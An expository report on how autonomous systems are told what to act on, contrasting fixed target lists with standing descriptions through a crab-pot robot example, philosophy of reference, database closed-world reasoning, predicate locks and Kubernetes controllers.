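# Listed Targets and Described Targets in Autonomous Systems

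## Two ways of telling a machine what to act on

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. A person must still tell it what to act on, such as which files to delete, which plants to pull up or which radar to strike. They can either list the objects individually or state a condition and let the machine act on whatever meets it. Both methods can pick out exactly the same objects on the day of the order, but their results differ when the world changes or the machine misjudges what is in front of it.

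A hypothetical robot clears abandoned crab pots from a bay. A crab pot is a wire cage that a fisher baits and leaves on the bottom, with a line up to a buoy and a numbered tag on the frame. The harbour office can give the robot one of two orders. The list order is to remove the pots tagged 1 to 12. The description order is to remove any abandoned crab pot in the bay. On Monday a diver surveys the bay and finds that the abandoned pots are exactly those tagged 1 to 12.

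That night pots 1, 2 and 3 wash out to sea. Two more pots, 13 and 14, break away from their buoys and their owners lose them. The bay also holds some forty pots in use, and a working pot with a season's weed on it looks much like an abandoned one.

On Tuesday, under the list order, the robot brings up pots 4 to 12. It searches for the other three but does not find them. Without a rule for missing pots, it might search until its battery runs down or lift another pot in place of a missing one (a substitute target). It leaves 13 and 14 on the bottom, although the harbour office would like them removed. The pots in use are safe as long as the robot reads tags correctly.

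Under the description order, a robot with perfect judgement brings up the eleven pots numbered 4 to 14. It does not look for the three that washed away, because the order does not mention them. But the robot's judgement will not be perfect, because whether a pot is abandoned depends on its owner and does not show on the pot. The robot has to go by signs such as weed, rust or a missing buoy, so it may also bring up pots in use that show the same signs.

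Real cleanups run into this last difficulty, and two American states have dealt with it by law. According to Texas Parks and Wildlife's *Abandoned Crab Trap Removal Program*, the state closes its waters to crab traps (another name for pots) for ten days from the third Friday of February, and any trap still in the water counts as litter. Before a 2001 law set up the program, only law enforcement officials could legally remove an abandoned trap; since 2002 volunteers have removed more than 40,000. The notice for 2026, Texas Parks and Wildlife's *Annual crab trap removal starts Feb. 20*, applies the rule even to traps tied to docks and forbids removal before February 20 or after March 1. Louisiana's fisheries agency, LDWF, has a similar rule, under which a trap in a closed area "shall be considered abandoned". A volunteer needs to know only where the trap is and what the date is, not what its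 owner intends. The target is still described rather than listed, since the law names no particular trap, and the same trap can fit the description on March 1 but not on March 2. The drawback is that a trap whose owner merely forgot the date also goes to the dump.

In this report, a target is anything someone intends a system to act on, such as a crab pot, a file, a plant, a radar or a person. A target list is a closed set of objects, each specified individually. A target description is a condition (in logic, a predicate) that makes anything satisfying it a target. An identifier, such as a tag number, a coordinate, a face or a key, is what the system uses to pick out a listed object.

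In symbols, with $x$ standing for anything at all and $p_1$ to $p_{12}$ for the twelve pots, the list order amounts to

$$\text{Target}(x) \leftrightarrow x = p_1 \lor x = p_2 \lor \dots \lor x = p_{12}$$

and the description order to

$$\text{Target}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{Pot}(x) \land \text{Abandoned}(x) \land \text{InBay}(x).$$

The first formula follows a pattern from database logic. Reiter (1983), in *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases*, expressed a table of three machine parts as the statement that a thing is a part if and only if it is identical with the first, the second or the third. So a list is, strictly speaking, also a description, but its only condition is identity with one of several particular things.

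Tags complicate this a little, because carrying tag 7 is itself a property that another pot could come to have. The list order works as a list only as long as tags and pots match one to one. Reiter's formulas similarly depend on what he called the unique name assumption, that different names in the database stand for different things. A pot with two tags would break that assumption, and two pots with the same tag would break the more basic assumption that each name stands for a single thing.

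### The same pots on Monday, different pots on Tuesday

On Monday the two orders share an extension but not an intension. The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is its meaning, the condition it expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* illustrates the difference with "human" and "featherless biped", which in fact apply to the same beings but could have applied to different ones. The logician Rudolf Carnap, who settled on this pair of words, defined intensions exactly enough to calculate with. He treated the intension of a predicate as a function that assigns an extension to every possible state of the world. Two predicates therefore have the same intension only if their extensions agree in every possible state, not just the actual one.

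Carnap's states are complete ways the world could be, but for the crab pots a state need only be the condition of the bay at one time. Given Monday's state, both orders return pots 1 to 12. Given Tuesday's, the list order still returns 1 to 12, three of which are now out at sea, while the description order returns 4 to 14. The orders now agree on nine pots and disagree on five. The list order is a constant function, because it returns the same twelve pots whatever happens in the bay. Nobody could have learned this on Monday by watching which pots the robot took, since either order would have sent it to the same twelve.

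Turning a description into a list also loses the reason each target was chosen. Ruth Barcan Marcus, who worked on the logic of necessity and identity, held that names are mere tags. A description may help to settle what a name designates, but the name has no meaning beyond that designation. Pot 7 is on the list because the diver judged it abandoned. The number 7 doesn't record that reason, so a robot that has only the number cannot detect when the reason no longer holds.

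The two orders also divide the work differently. According to *Semantics*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, the rules of a language fix an intension completely, but finding the extension may also take empirical investigation. Carnap's example is whether Scott belongs to the class of human beings, which someone has to check by looking. With the list order, the diver checked the pots on Monday, and the robot only has to find the tags. With the description order, the robot checks each pot itself. A mistake by the diver stays in the list until somebody corrects it, whereas the robot can make a new mistake at every pot.

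### What the record leaves out

A machine that works from a record needs a rule for what the record omits. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published as a book chapter in 1978) distinguished two rules. Under the closed-world assumption, a positive fact that can't be proved from the database counts as false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. His example is an airline database, where someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect those cities.

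The same paper gives a smaller example. A school has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B, and that c teaches C. If the query is who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is c and d, while the open-world answer is nobody, because the database does not prove the negative for any of the four. To get the closed-world answers under the open-world rule, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts alongside the four positive ones. The imbalance is much worse in realistic cases, as Reiter pointed out in *On Reasoning by Default*. Air Canada does not connect Vancouver with Moscow, or Toronto with Bombay, and no schedule could print all such facts.

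The closed-world rule assumes complete knowledge of the domain, as Reiter said explicitly in both papers. If nobody knows whether Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago, the missing entry still leads to the conclusion that it does not. Partial knowledge causes a worse problem. Suppose the diver reports that either pot 20 or pot 21 is abandoned but could not tell which. The report doesn't establish that either particular pot is abandoned, so the rule makes both statements false, and the database then contradicts the report. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one positive component. A plain table of tag numbers is such a database.

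Or suppose a fisher phones to say that one pot has gone missing, but cannot remember its number. Reiter handled such cases in his 1983 paper by giving the unknown individual its own name, say $w$, and adding "or $x = w$" to the formula for the table. Since $w$ could be pot 20, pot 35, or one of the twelve already on the list, the database no longer implies, for any known pot off the list, that the pot is not abandoned.

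A database can also be missing either a fact about an object or the object itself. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, distinguished the closed-world assumption from what he called domain closure, the assumption that the database includes every individual that exists. If the robot's map shows pot 13 without marking it as abandoned, the closed-world assumption implies that it is not abandoned. If a pot drifts in from the next bay and is not on the map, domain closure implies that there is no such pot.

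Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, assumes both kinds of closure. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes the standard format, in which a problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. Any fact not listed as holding at the start counts as false. In the paper's smart-home example, the file lists four keys and states that the agent owns three of them, so the agent does not own the fourth. Classical planning also assumes that only the planned actions change the environment, so the model leaves out a tide that carries off three pots.

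If an order to such a planner describes its targets, as in the goal that every abandoned pot be ashore, "every" covers only the pots in the planner's object list. A pot that arrives later cannot become a target, even if it is abandoned. A description can cover new objects only if the system can add them to its object list while it runs.

Agents built on language models can still rely on closed object lists. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built a household agent in which a language model chooses goals and a classical planner works out the actions. Every object has a unique identifier, such as apple_1, and the model's instructions state that it cannot see or interact with anything not on the list. The instructions also restrict what can be done with each object. For example, unless the file lists a desk as something to sit on, the model must assume that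 nobody can sit on it, whatever common sense suggests. This is harmless in a simulated home with 94 objects, because the simulator's inventory includes everything there. The paper nevertheless counts the agent's inability to discover new uses for objects, such as using a bowl as a lid, as a significant limitation.

A bay has no such inventory. It is an open world, where objects turn up that nobody recorded. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* describes the open-world assumption as the view that an agent does not know everything and so cannot draw conclusions from what it fails to derive. That assumption fits a robot under water, but the robot still has to decide whether to lift the pot in front of it, even when the pot's status is unknown.

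The list order settles whether pot 13 is a target without requiring the robot to believe anything false about the bay. The order is "these twelve and no others", so pot 13 is not a target because the harbour office did not make it one, and nothing the robot finds on the seabed can show otherwise. The list can still be wrong as a record of which pots are abandoned, and by Tuesday it is. A sensible robot could treat the list as complete when it decides what to lift, and treat its map as possibly incomplete when it steers around things.

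The basic problem with a list is that it keeps entries somebody should have removed. If the owner of pot 9 returns and baits it again, the robot will still haul it out. The basic problem with a description is that it lets in new objects nobody meant to include, either because they fit its wording or because the machine wrongly judges that they do. Recognition systems misjudge in this way when they make open-set errors, mistaking an unfamiliar kind of object for one they know.

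## Meaning a particular thing and meaning whatever fits

The difference between the harbour office's two orders also appears in ordinary wanting. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, illustrated it with the sentence "I want a sloop", a sloop being a sailing boat with one mast. The speaker may want one particular sloop and no other, perhaps one for sale at the next pier, or may want only "relief from slooplessness", which any sloop would provide. Quine called these the relational and notional senses. They are more commonly called the de re (Latin for "about the thing") and de dicto ("about what is said") readings.

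Spanish marks the difference in the verb. "Procuro un perro que habla" means that I am looking for a certain dog, which talks. With the subjunctive "hable" at the end, it means that I would like to find a talking dog, whichever it is. English leaves the listener to guess, but logical notation separates the two readings of the sloop sentence:

$$\exists x\,(\text{Sloop}(x) \land \text{Want}(\text{I have } x))$$

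$$\text{Want}(\exists x\,(\text{Sloop}(x) \land \text{I have } x))$$

The quantifier $\exists x$ means "there is something, call it $x$, such that", the sign $\land$ means "and", and the brackets after "Want" enclose what the speaker wants. In the upper formula the quantifier is outside those brackets, so there is a particular boat that the speaker wants. In the lower formula it is inside, so the speaker wants only to own some sloop or other. The lower formula could be true even if nobody had ever built a sloop.

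Quine thought belief showed the contrast best. Most people believe that there are spies, but they don't believe of any particular person that he or she is a spy. Similarly, before the diver goes down on Monday, the harbour office can want the abandoned pots removed without wanting any particular pot removed.

The office wants all the abandoned pots out, so its orders need the quantifier $\forall x$ ("for everything, call it $x$") and an arrow for "if ... then":

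$$\forall x\,(\text{AbandonedPot}(x) \rightarrow \text{Want}(\text{Removed}(x)))$$

$$\text{Want}(\forall x\,(\text{AbandonedPot}(x) \rightarrow \text{Removed}(x)))$$

The upper formula expresses the list order. On Monday, after the survey, it amounts to twelve separate wishes, one for each pot. The word "abandoned" helps us say which pots the wishes are about, but it isn't part of any wish, and "surveyed by the diver" would have identified the pots equally well. The lower formula is a single wish that contains the description.

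Quine revised his own formula for the particular sloop because of a difficulty that he explained with a story. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes him to be a spy. Ralph has also once seen a pillar of the community at the beach, and believes that he is no spy. Both are the same man, Bernard Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy depends on how one picks Ortcutt out, and a bare $x$ inside the belief does not pick him out in any way. Quine therefore treated such a belief as a relation between the believer, the object and an attribute. Ralph believes spyhood of Ortcutt, whatever anyone calls him. For the sloop, the corrected version is that there is a sloop of which I wish that I have it. Cohen (2008) asks why Quine gave "want" two senses, when the formulas seem to differ only in where the quantifier stands. He did so because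 the simple formula puts a variable in a place where, as with Ortcutt, the choice of name affects the truth.

A harbour office can easily end up in Ralph's position. Suppose a clerk puts pot 7 on the removal list and also tells the robot to leave alone the pot that a marine biologist is using to study weed growth. She does not know that the biologist is using pot 7, so she wants the same pot both removed and left alone. Quine noted that Ralph's two beliefs about Ortcutt do not make a single contradictory belief, and the clerk isn't being irrational either. But the robot cannot do both, and it will find the conflict only if it can work out that the two orders concern the same pot.

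Quine also held that one can generally pass from a belief about "the man seen at the beach" to a belief of that man. Critics found this step too easy. Someone who merely thinks that spies exist, and that no two are the same height, will agree that the shortest spy is a spy. If the step is valid in this case, he has a suspect, and the difference between the two readings disappears. *Quantifiers and propositional attitudes* (2008), a reply to such critics, attributes the problem to conflating the notional and relational senses with Quine's two-part and three-part relations. Whichever side is right, the example bears on how orders are understood. "Remove the heaviest abandoned pot" applies to exactly one pot, but an office that gives this order need not have any particular pot in mind.

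### Names that stay with their objects

In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke called a term a rigid designator if it picks out the same object in every possible world. "Pot 7" is rigid, and "the rustiest pot in the bay" is not, even if pot 7 is now the rustiest. Carnap's function for a rigid designator is constant.

People often use a description to assign a name. The diver might tell the office, "Call the one wedged under the pier number 7." The name then stays with that pot after the current carries it out from under the pier. *Kripke*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes on the book, explains that Kripke faulted the logician Gottlob Frege for using "sense" to mean both a term's meaning and the way its reference is determined. A description can determine what a name refers to without being the name's meaning.

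However, the robot in the bay relies on a tag reader, so it works with a non-rigid description, "whichever pot carries tag 7", rather than a rigid name.

### Five tests on the crab-pot robot

Since the two orders covered the same pots on Monday, any test of which one a robot is following has to change something in the bay. In two tests, pots start or stop fitting the description after the survey. The other three are based on the conditions each order depends on. The list works only if every listed pot is still there and the robot can tell it from all others, while the description requires, at most, that something fits. The table shows each test's result for a robot that perceives and judges perfectly.

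| Change in the bay | List order: pots 1 to 12 | Description order: any abandoned pot |
|---|---|---|
| A newcomer fits: pot 13 breaks loose and its owner gives it up | Leaves pot 13 | Lifts pot 13 |
| A target loses the property: the owner of pot 9 returns and baits it | Lifts pot 9 | Leaves pot 9 |
| A duplicate appears: an abandoned pot drifts in that looks just like pot 7, tag included | Lifts only the pot the diver listed | Lifts both |
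| A target vanishes: pot 3 washes out to sea | Cannot complete the order | Can complete the order without it |
| Nothing fits: owners come back for every abandoned pot and put it to use again | Lifts all twelve | Lifts nothing |

The duplicate is harder than it looks in the table. Under the list order, only the pot the diver saw is correct, but the robot may have no way to tell which of the two that is. Under the description order, the robot doesn't need to know which pot the diver saw, because both fit the description.

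When nothing fits the description, whether an order can be carried out depends on its wording. "Remove every abandoned pot" is trivially satisfied in a bay that has none, whereas "bring me an abandoned pot" cannot be obeyed. Both orders are still meaningful. Quine pointed out that a person can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, even though both classes are empty and therefore the same class. Likewise, a robot told to remove abandoned eel traps and a robot told to remove abandoned lobster pots might both sit idle for a month, but if an abandoned eel trap drifted in, only the first robot would have to remove it.

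A single test result is weak evidence with a real robot. If the robot leaves pot 13 on the bottom, it may be following the list, or it may have failed to see the pot in murky water. If it also lifts pot 9, which is freshly baited, the evidence that it is following the list is much stronger, because a robot following the description would have had to miss a pot it should lift and lift one it should leave. When a system learned its goal in training, there is no written order for a tester to read, so this kind of behaviour may be most of the evidence available.

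### When the words miss the object

The wording of an order does not always show whether the speaker means a particular target or whatever fits the description. Donnellan (1966) argued in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* that speakers use the same phrase in two ways. In the attributive use, the speaker means whoever or whatever fits the description. In the referential use, the speaker has someone or something in mind and uses the description only to help the audience identify it.

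In his best-known example, a guest at a party sees an interesting-looking person with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass holds only water, but the guest has still asked about that man, and anyone who knows him can answer. In a second version, the chairman of the local Teetotalers Union hears that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party and asks the same question. If the report is false, the chairman hasn't asked about anyone, and his question has no straightforward answer.

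Donnellan also applied this to orders, such as "Bring me the book on the table." In the referential case, a helper who finds no book on the table but sees one beside it can bring that one, which may well be the book the speaker meant, and ask. In the attributive case, the speaker has just heard that somebody put a book on a prize antique table, where nothing should be. If the table is bare, no other book will satisfy the order.

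Donnellan argued that knowing which object fits a description doesn't make the speaker's use of it referential. Suppose everyone believes Jones murdered Smith, and a speaker argues from the brutality of the killing that Smith's murderer must be insane. The speaker means whoever did it, so if the killer turns out to be someone else who is in fact insane, the speaker was right. Likewise, a harbour office that knows all twelve tag numbers on Monday can still mean "whatever is abandoned" by its order, rather than a list of those twelve.

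The referential use tolerates much error. A speaker who mistakes a man's umbrella for a walking stick still refers to the man carrying it. If the "man" is a rock, Donnellan thought that the speaker has referred to the rock, although it no longer makes much sense to ask whether it is the professor of history. Reference fails only when nothing is there, as with a trick of the light. A machine given a pointed-out target can meet all of these cases. If an operator marks a sonar echo and orders "lift that pot", but the echo comes from a boulder, the robot can identify exactly which object the operator meant and still should not lift it.

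Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, replied that examples like the martini show something about speakers, not about what descriptions mean. The semantic referent of a phrase is what the words pick out under the conventions of the language. The speaker's referent is the object the speaker wishes to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent (Kripke's definition, quoted in *Kripke on Donnellan*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes). In Kripke's version of the party, someone sees a teetotaller and says that the man over there drinking champagne is happy tonight. The speaker meant the teetotaller, but the words did not pick him out, so his being happy does not make the sentence true. Kripke's main argument was that people would make such remarks even in a language whose descriptions were stipulated to apply only to what fits them. The remarks therefore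 can't show that English descriptions have a second meaning.

The two philosophers disagree less than this suggests. Donnellan himself doubted that the words were ambiguous. He suggested that the difference lay in the speaker's intentions, but admitted that he had no argument for this. They do disagree about whether someone who misdescribes a thing can still have said something true of it. The corresponding question for an order is what counts as obeying it.

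Suppose an officer sees a weedy pot on the mud near the red channel marker from the harbour office window and tells the robot to bring in the abandoned pot by the red marker. That pot is in use, but its buoy is snagged out of sight. Another pot, which really is abandoned, lies a few metres away, hidden from her. On Kripke's account, the words pick out the hidden pot, while the officer meant the weedy one. In *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, Leth (2020) argues that the semantic referent plays no part in such exchanges, because hearers are always concerned with what the speaker meant. If the hearer is cooperating, the speaker's referent is what the speaker presents as the referent, but if speaker and hearer are in conflict, it is what the hearer perceives it to be.

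Knowing which pot she meant still does not settle what the robot should do. She wants the weedy pot gone only because she thinks it is abandoned, and if she learned that it wasn't, she would presumably send the robot for the other one. Donnellan's helper can sensibly bring the likely object and ask if it is the right one. This works for books because nothing is lost if the answer is no. But a robot has to ask before it removes a pot that someone is fishing, and a machine has to ask before it destroys anything.

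### What a robot has to know about its target

AI researchers took up the distinction for practical reasons. Kronfeld (1988), in *Donnellan's Distinction As An Adequacy Test For A Referring Model*, analysed the cognitive structures behind the two uses as a first step towards a model of how speakers refer to things. Others asked what a robot must know about an object before it can act on it.

In 1985 the AI researcher Robert Moore proposed a strict answer, that an agent must know a standard name for the object, which in Kripke's terms is a rigid designator. This is plainly right for a combination lock, since someone who knows the number only as "the combination of this safe" cannot open the safe. But it is too strict for most physical objects. In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990), Lespérance and Levesque argued that an agent can act on an object without de re knowledge of it, as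 long as the agent knows where the object is relative to itself. They developed the point in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995). A robot that knows something lies a metre ahead can generally pick it up, even if the robot does not know its own position on any map. Such knowledge is indexical, meaning that its content depends on who has it and where, like the content of "here" and "in front of me".

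This answers half the question for the crab-pot robot, which needs only a pot's relative position to grip it under either order. To decide whether to grip it, a robot with the description order has to judge whether the pot is abandoned, which it can do without knowing which pot it is, while a robot with the list order has to connect "the pot in front of me" with "pot 7". So something like Moore's requirement still applies to lists, but to choosing the target rather than handling it.

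Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, went further and built a program that worked without fixed identities. Pengi plays the video game Pengo, which *Situated Activity*, by Spector, describes as a maze of ice blocks where bees chase a penguin and kill it if they get close. Pengi has no explicit model of this world. It picks things out by their relation to the penguin and their part in what the penguin is doing, for instance as the bee that is now attacking. When a different bee takes over the attack, the program does not need to register the change. This suits a game in which every bee is equally dangerous. It would not work for an order to catch one particular bee among many that look alike, because Pengi would have no way to find that bee once another had taken its place.

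A system given a description can also end up acting as if it had a list with one entry. A robot told to fetch any red block has to choose one and keep track of it while moving its arm. If it tracks that block too rigidly, it may push aside a nearer red block as an obstacle, even though that block would satisfy the order just as well. To prevent this, the designer has to let the robot change its choice on the way and decide how often it may do so, since a robot that reconsiders at every moment may never pick up a block.

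## When membership is decided

On Monday the diver used a description, "abandoned pot in the bay", to make a list. The two orders can therefore use the same description and differ only in when someone applies it. The harbour office can apply it once and keep the resulting list, or have the robot apply it repeatedly while working.

Let $D_t$ be the set of objects that exist at time $t$, let $F(x,t)$ mean that $x$ fits the description at time $t$, and let $T_t$ be the set of targets at that time. If the office simply names twelve pots, the targets are a fixed set:

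$$T_t = \{p_1, p_2, \dots, p_{12}\}$$

If the office applies the description at time zero and freezes the result, it has a snapshot:

$$T_t = \{x \in D_0 : F(x,0)\}$$

If the robot applies the description afresh at every step, to whatever objects then exist, it has a standing description:

$$T_t = \{x \in D_t : F(x,t)\}$$

The right-hand side of the snapshot formula doesn't contain $t$, so from time zero onwards a snapshot behaves exactly like a fixed set. But a snapshot comes from a condition, and if the office keeps the condition and the date with the list, someone can later check whether each entry still meets the condition. No such check is possible if the harbour master picked twelve pots on a whim.

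### Newcomers and stale entries

A frozen set leaves out objects that come to fit the description later, and it keeps stale entries, which are listed objects that no longer fit. The diver's list had both errors by Tuesday because nobody had updated it.

Some conditions can produce only one of these errors. Once someone has reported a pot lost, that fact is permanent, so a snapshot of reported pots can miss later reports but never goes stale. A pot can stop meeting the condition "nobody has touched it since 1 January" but can't start meeting it, so a snapshot of those pots can go stale but can't miss later additions. Abandonment can begin and end, so a snapshot of abandoned pots can have both errors.

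Database software offers the choice as a setting. A cursor lets a program step through query results row by row. According to Microsoft's *Cursor Types*, a static cursor always shows the results as they were when the program opened it, while a dynamic cursor reflects every change. Microsoft's *Keyset-Driven Cursors* describes a type in between, which saves the matching rows' keys (their identifiers) at the start and uses them to fetch each row's current values. Rows that other users insert never appear, and a deleted row leaves a "hole" in the results. Changing a row's key also leaves a hole, much as the robot would lose pot 7 if someone gave the pot a new tag.

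A row can also change so that it no longer matches the query. In Sybase's *Keyset-driven cursor*, such a row stays in the results until the program closes and reopens the cursor, so the program can receive a row whose current values show that it no longer qualifies. Similarly, a robot with the list order can find fresh bait in pot 9 while the pot is still on its list.

### A list that a rule rebuilds every night

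Suppose the harbour office has software that reads the fishers' reports and writes a new removal list every midnight. With $t$ in days and $\lfloor t \rfloor$ for the most recent midnight, the targets are

$$T_t = \{x \in D_{\lfloor t \rfloor} : F(x,\lfloor t \rfloor)\}.$$

A pot whose owner gives it up at noon becomes a target at midnight. A pot that its owner baits again at nine in the morning remains a target for another fifteen hours. If someone tested the robot on a single afternoon by setting a newly abandoned pot in front of it, the robot would leave the pot alone and appear to be following a list. Over a week it would appear to be following a description, with a delay of up to a day. (It would miss a pot that somebody abandoned at noon and reclaimed by six, so strictly the office is sampling the description once a day.)

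How much the delay matters depends on how fast the bay changes. Suppose owners return to abandoned pots at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per pot per day, and the office rebuilds the list every $h$ days. If no owner who has come back abandons the pot again before the next rebuild, the average share of stale entries is

$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda h}}{\lambda h}.$$

With one return per pot every ten days on average, about 5 per cent of a nightly list is stale at a typical moment, compared with 28 per cent of a weekly list. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied the general problem of keeping a local copy of someone else's data up to date. They checked their analysis against data they collected from 270 websites over more than four months and reported that a better refresh policy kept the copy significantly fresher than the policies then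 in use did.

If an officer must approve each new pot before it becomes a target, the nightly list is arguably a real list again. Her review adds a safeguard that the rule alone lacks, but only if she would reject a wrong entry. If she sees only a tag number and the word "abandoned", she has nothing to judge by except the rule's own output. Even with good photographs, three hundred entries a night would leave her little time for each. The office could test the arrangement by adding a few working pots to the nightly batch and checking whether she rejects them. If she approves them, the robot is in effect following the description.

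Even a careful reviewer of new entries never sees an abandoned pot that the rule missed, and she doesn't recheck pot 9, which she rightly approved a week ago. She approves entries on different dates, so the list mixes recent checks with much older ones. Reviewing each new entry does restore the character of a list for additions, provided the reviewer examines the object itself. Somebody still has to remove old entries, which is a large part of maintaining military target lists.

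### Phantom records

Database researchers encountered the problem of newcomers in the 1970s, when many users began to work on the same records at once. *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* (Eswaran, Gray and colleagues, 1976) uses the example of a bank that keeps one table of accounts and another of total assets at each location. A transaction is a group of operations that together leave the database consistent. While it runs, it can lock records so that no other transaction changes them.

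Suppose one transaction checks that the Napa balances add up to the Napa total, which is $800. It locks every Napa account it finds and adds up the balances. Before it reads the total, a second transaction opens a new Napa account.

| Account | Location | Balance | Does the first transaction lock it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Napa | $300 | Yes |
| 102 | Napa | $500 | Yes |
| 201 | Sonoma | $400 | No, because it is not in Napa |
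| 103, opened during the check | Napa | $200 | No, because it did not exist |

The second transaction correctly raises the Napa total to $1,000. The first then reads that total, compares it with its own sum of $800, and reports a discrepancy that doesn't exist. Every lock worked, and accounts 101 and 102 did not change. But the first transaction needed all the Napa accounts to stay as they were, and it locked only the ones that existed. Transferring account 201 from Sonoma to Napa would have caused the same error without any new account.

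Eswaran and colleagues called the missing records phantoms. In their simplest case, a transaction looks for a record and doesn't find it. If it relies on the record's absence, it has to prevent other transactions from creating the record, so it has to lock something that doesn't exist. A transaction can't lock the possible Napa accounts one by one, because there are infinitely many combinations of account number and balance.

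They therefore proposed locking a condition, such as "Location = Napa", instead of individual records. While one transaction holds this predicate lock, no other can insert, delete or modify any record that satisfies the condition. A transaction that moves an account from Napa to Sonoma needs a lock that covers both locations. Locking one record is a special case in which only that record satisfies the condition.

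Predicate locks can make a transaction wait even when it shares no records with another. Two locks conflict if any possible record would satisfy both conditions and at least one of the transactions is writing. If one transaction is reading the Napa accounts and another is trying to change all accounts with more than $500, the second has to wait because a Napa account with $501 is possible, even though the table contains no account that large. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary conditions overlap, so Eswaran and colleagues restricted the locks to combinations of simple comparisons between a field and a constant.

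A snapshot leaves out phantoms, whereas a predicate lock prevents them by blocking the changes that would create them. A database can do this because every change goes through the software that manages the locks. The harbour office could forbid fishers to set pots while the robot works, but the tide could still bring one in.

### A controller that takes over what it did not create

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many computers, routinely uses standing descriptions. It runs programs in units called pods, and a controller called a ReplicaSet keeps a chosen number of them running. According to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, the user supplies that number, a template for making new pods, and a selector, which is a condition on the labels that pods carry. The ReplicaSet acquires any pod that matches the selector and has no other controller, whoever created it.

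In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a ReplicaSet keeps three pods with the label "tier: frontend". A user then creates two more by hand, pod1 and pod2, with the same label. The ReplicaSet immediately acquires both and terminates them, because it already has three. If the user creates pod1 and pod2 before the ReplicaSet, it keeps both and makes only one new pod. The description and the pods are the same in both cases, so only the order decides whether the user's pods survive. The user's pods run different software from the pods in the template, but the selector tests only the label. The documentation strongly recommends against giving hand-made pods a label that matches a ReplicaSet's selector.

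Pods can leave in the same way. An engineer who wants to examine a faulty pod can change its label, and the ReplicaSet then stops managing it and creates a replacement.

With selectors alone, two controllers could claim the same pod. Controllers with overlapping selectors had been sending objects back and forth or causing operations to hang. *ControllerRef proposal* (2017), by gmarek and enisoc (user names), uses an owner reference on each object to identify its managing controller, and allows at most one such controller per object. A controller may adopt an object that has no managing controller, but it must not edit or delete an object that belongs to another controller, or count it as one of its own. If two controllers try to adopt the same object, the first to write its reference succeeds and the other fails.

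According to Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents*, the reference contains the owner's name and a unique identifier. It works like an entry on a list, except that it is stored on the pod instead of with the controller. Membership can still change because, according to comments in the Kubernetes controller code, a controller adopts ownerless objects that match its selector and releases owned objects that no longer match. A ReplicaSet therefore keeps selecting pods by description, but it skips those that another controller already owns. This protects a pod with its own controller even if somebody gives it the wrong label, but it would not have protected pod1 and pod2, which had no controller.

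### Between the check and the use

A system that follows a standing description can also act on old information, because some time always passes between a check and the action that depends on it. Before a ReplicaSet adopts its first pod in a round of updates, Kubernetes can fetch the ReplicaSet's latest record, and it blocks the adoption if someone has begun to delete that ReplicaSet. It checks at most once per round, so any later adoptions in the round rely on a result that may be out of date.

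Programmers call this weakness a time-of-check time-of-use race, or TOCTOU. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that runs with full administrative rights on behalf of ordinary users. The program checks whether the user may write to a file with a certain name, then opens the file with that name. In between, an attacker can replace the file with a symbolic link, which redirects the name to another file. The program then uses its own rights to change a file that the attacker did not have permission to change.

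In this example, the name now leads to a different file, and the approved file may be unchanged. In other cases, the name leads to the same object, but the object's condition has changed. Both can happen with the list order. Between Monday's survey and Tuesday's lift, someone could move tag 7 to another pot, or the owner of pot 7 could bait it again. A user who lets an AI agent delete all files matching a pattern runs a similar risk, because a new file can match before the command runs.

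MITRE recommends locking the resource before the check, so that the program uses the same thing it checked. If that is impossible, shortening the time between the check and the use makes an attack harder but does not remove the weakness. MITRE also suggests checking again after the action, which helps only if someone can still undo it.

The robot can do something like locking first by gripping a pot, inspecting it while holding it, and then either lifting it or letting go. This ensures that any pot it lifts is the one it inspected. But the owner can still decide during the inspection to come back for the pot in the morning. The pot is then no longer abandoned, and the robot has no way to find this out on the seabed.

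## How a machine finds the object on its list

Under the list order, the robot only has to find the listed pots, but it finds them by their tags, so for pot 7 it will lift whatever pot carries a 7. One might conclude that a list of physical objects is really a set of descriptions, one per entry. In steps, the argument is this:

1. A machine detects objects only through sensor readings.
2. For each object on its list it stores an identifier, which records something about the object, such as its number, position or appearance.
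3. To act on a listed object, it has to decide whether the thing it senses now is that object, and it decides by comparing its readings with the record.
4. Anything whose readings are close enough to the record passes, including objects nobody listed.
5. So for the machine each entry is a condition that new objects can come to satisfy, and such a condition is a description.

The robot doesn't need to make the comparison if the diver ties a line from pot 7 to the robot, because it can then haul in the line. In software, a capability (an unforgeable reference to one resource) can serve the same purpose. But most lists of physical objects come without such a line, because the person who made the list leaves before the machine arrives.

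A better reply is that a test for identity differs from a test for a class, because at most one object should pass it. If $M_7(x)$ means that $x$ passes the test for pot 7, then the test should satisfy

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,(M_7(x) \land M_7(y) \rightarrow x = y).$$

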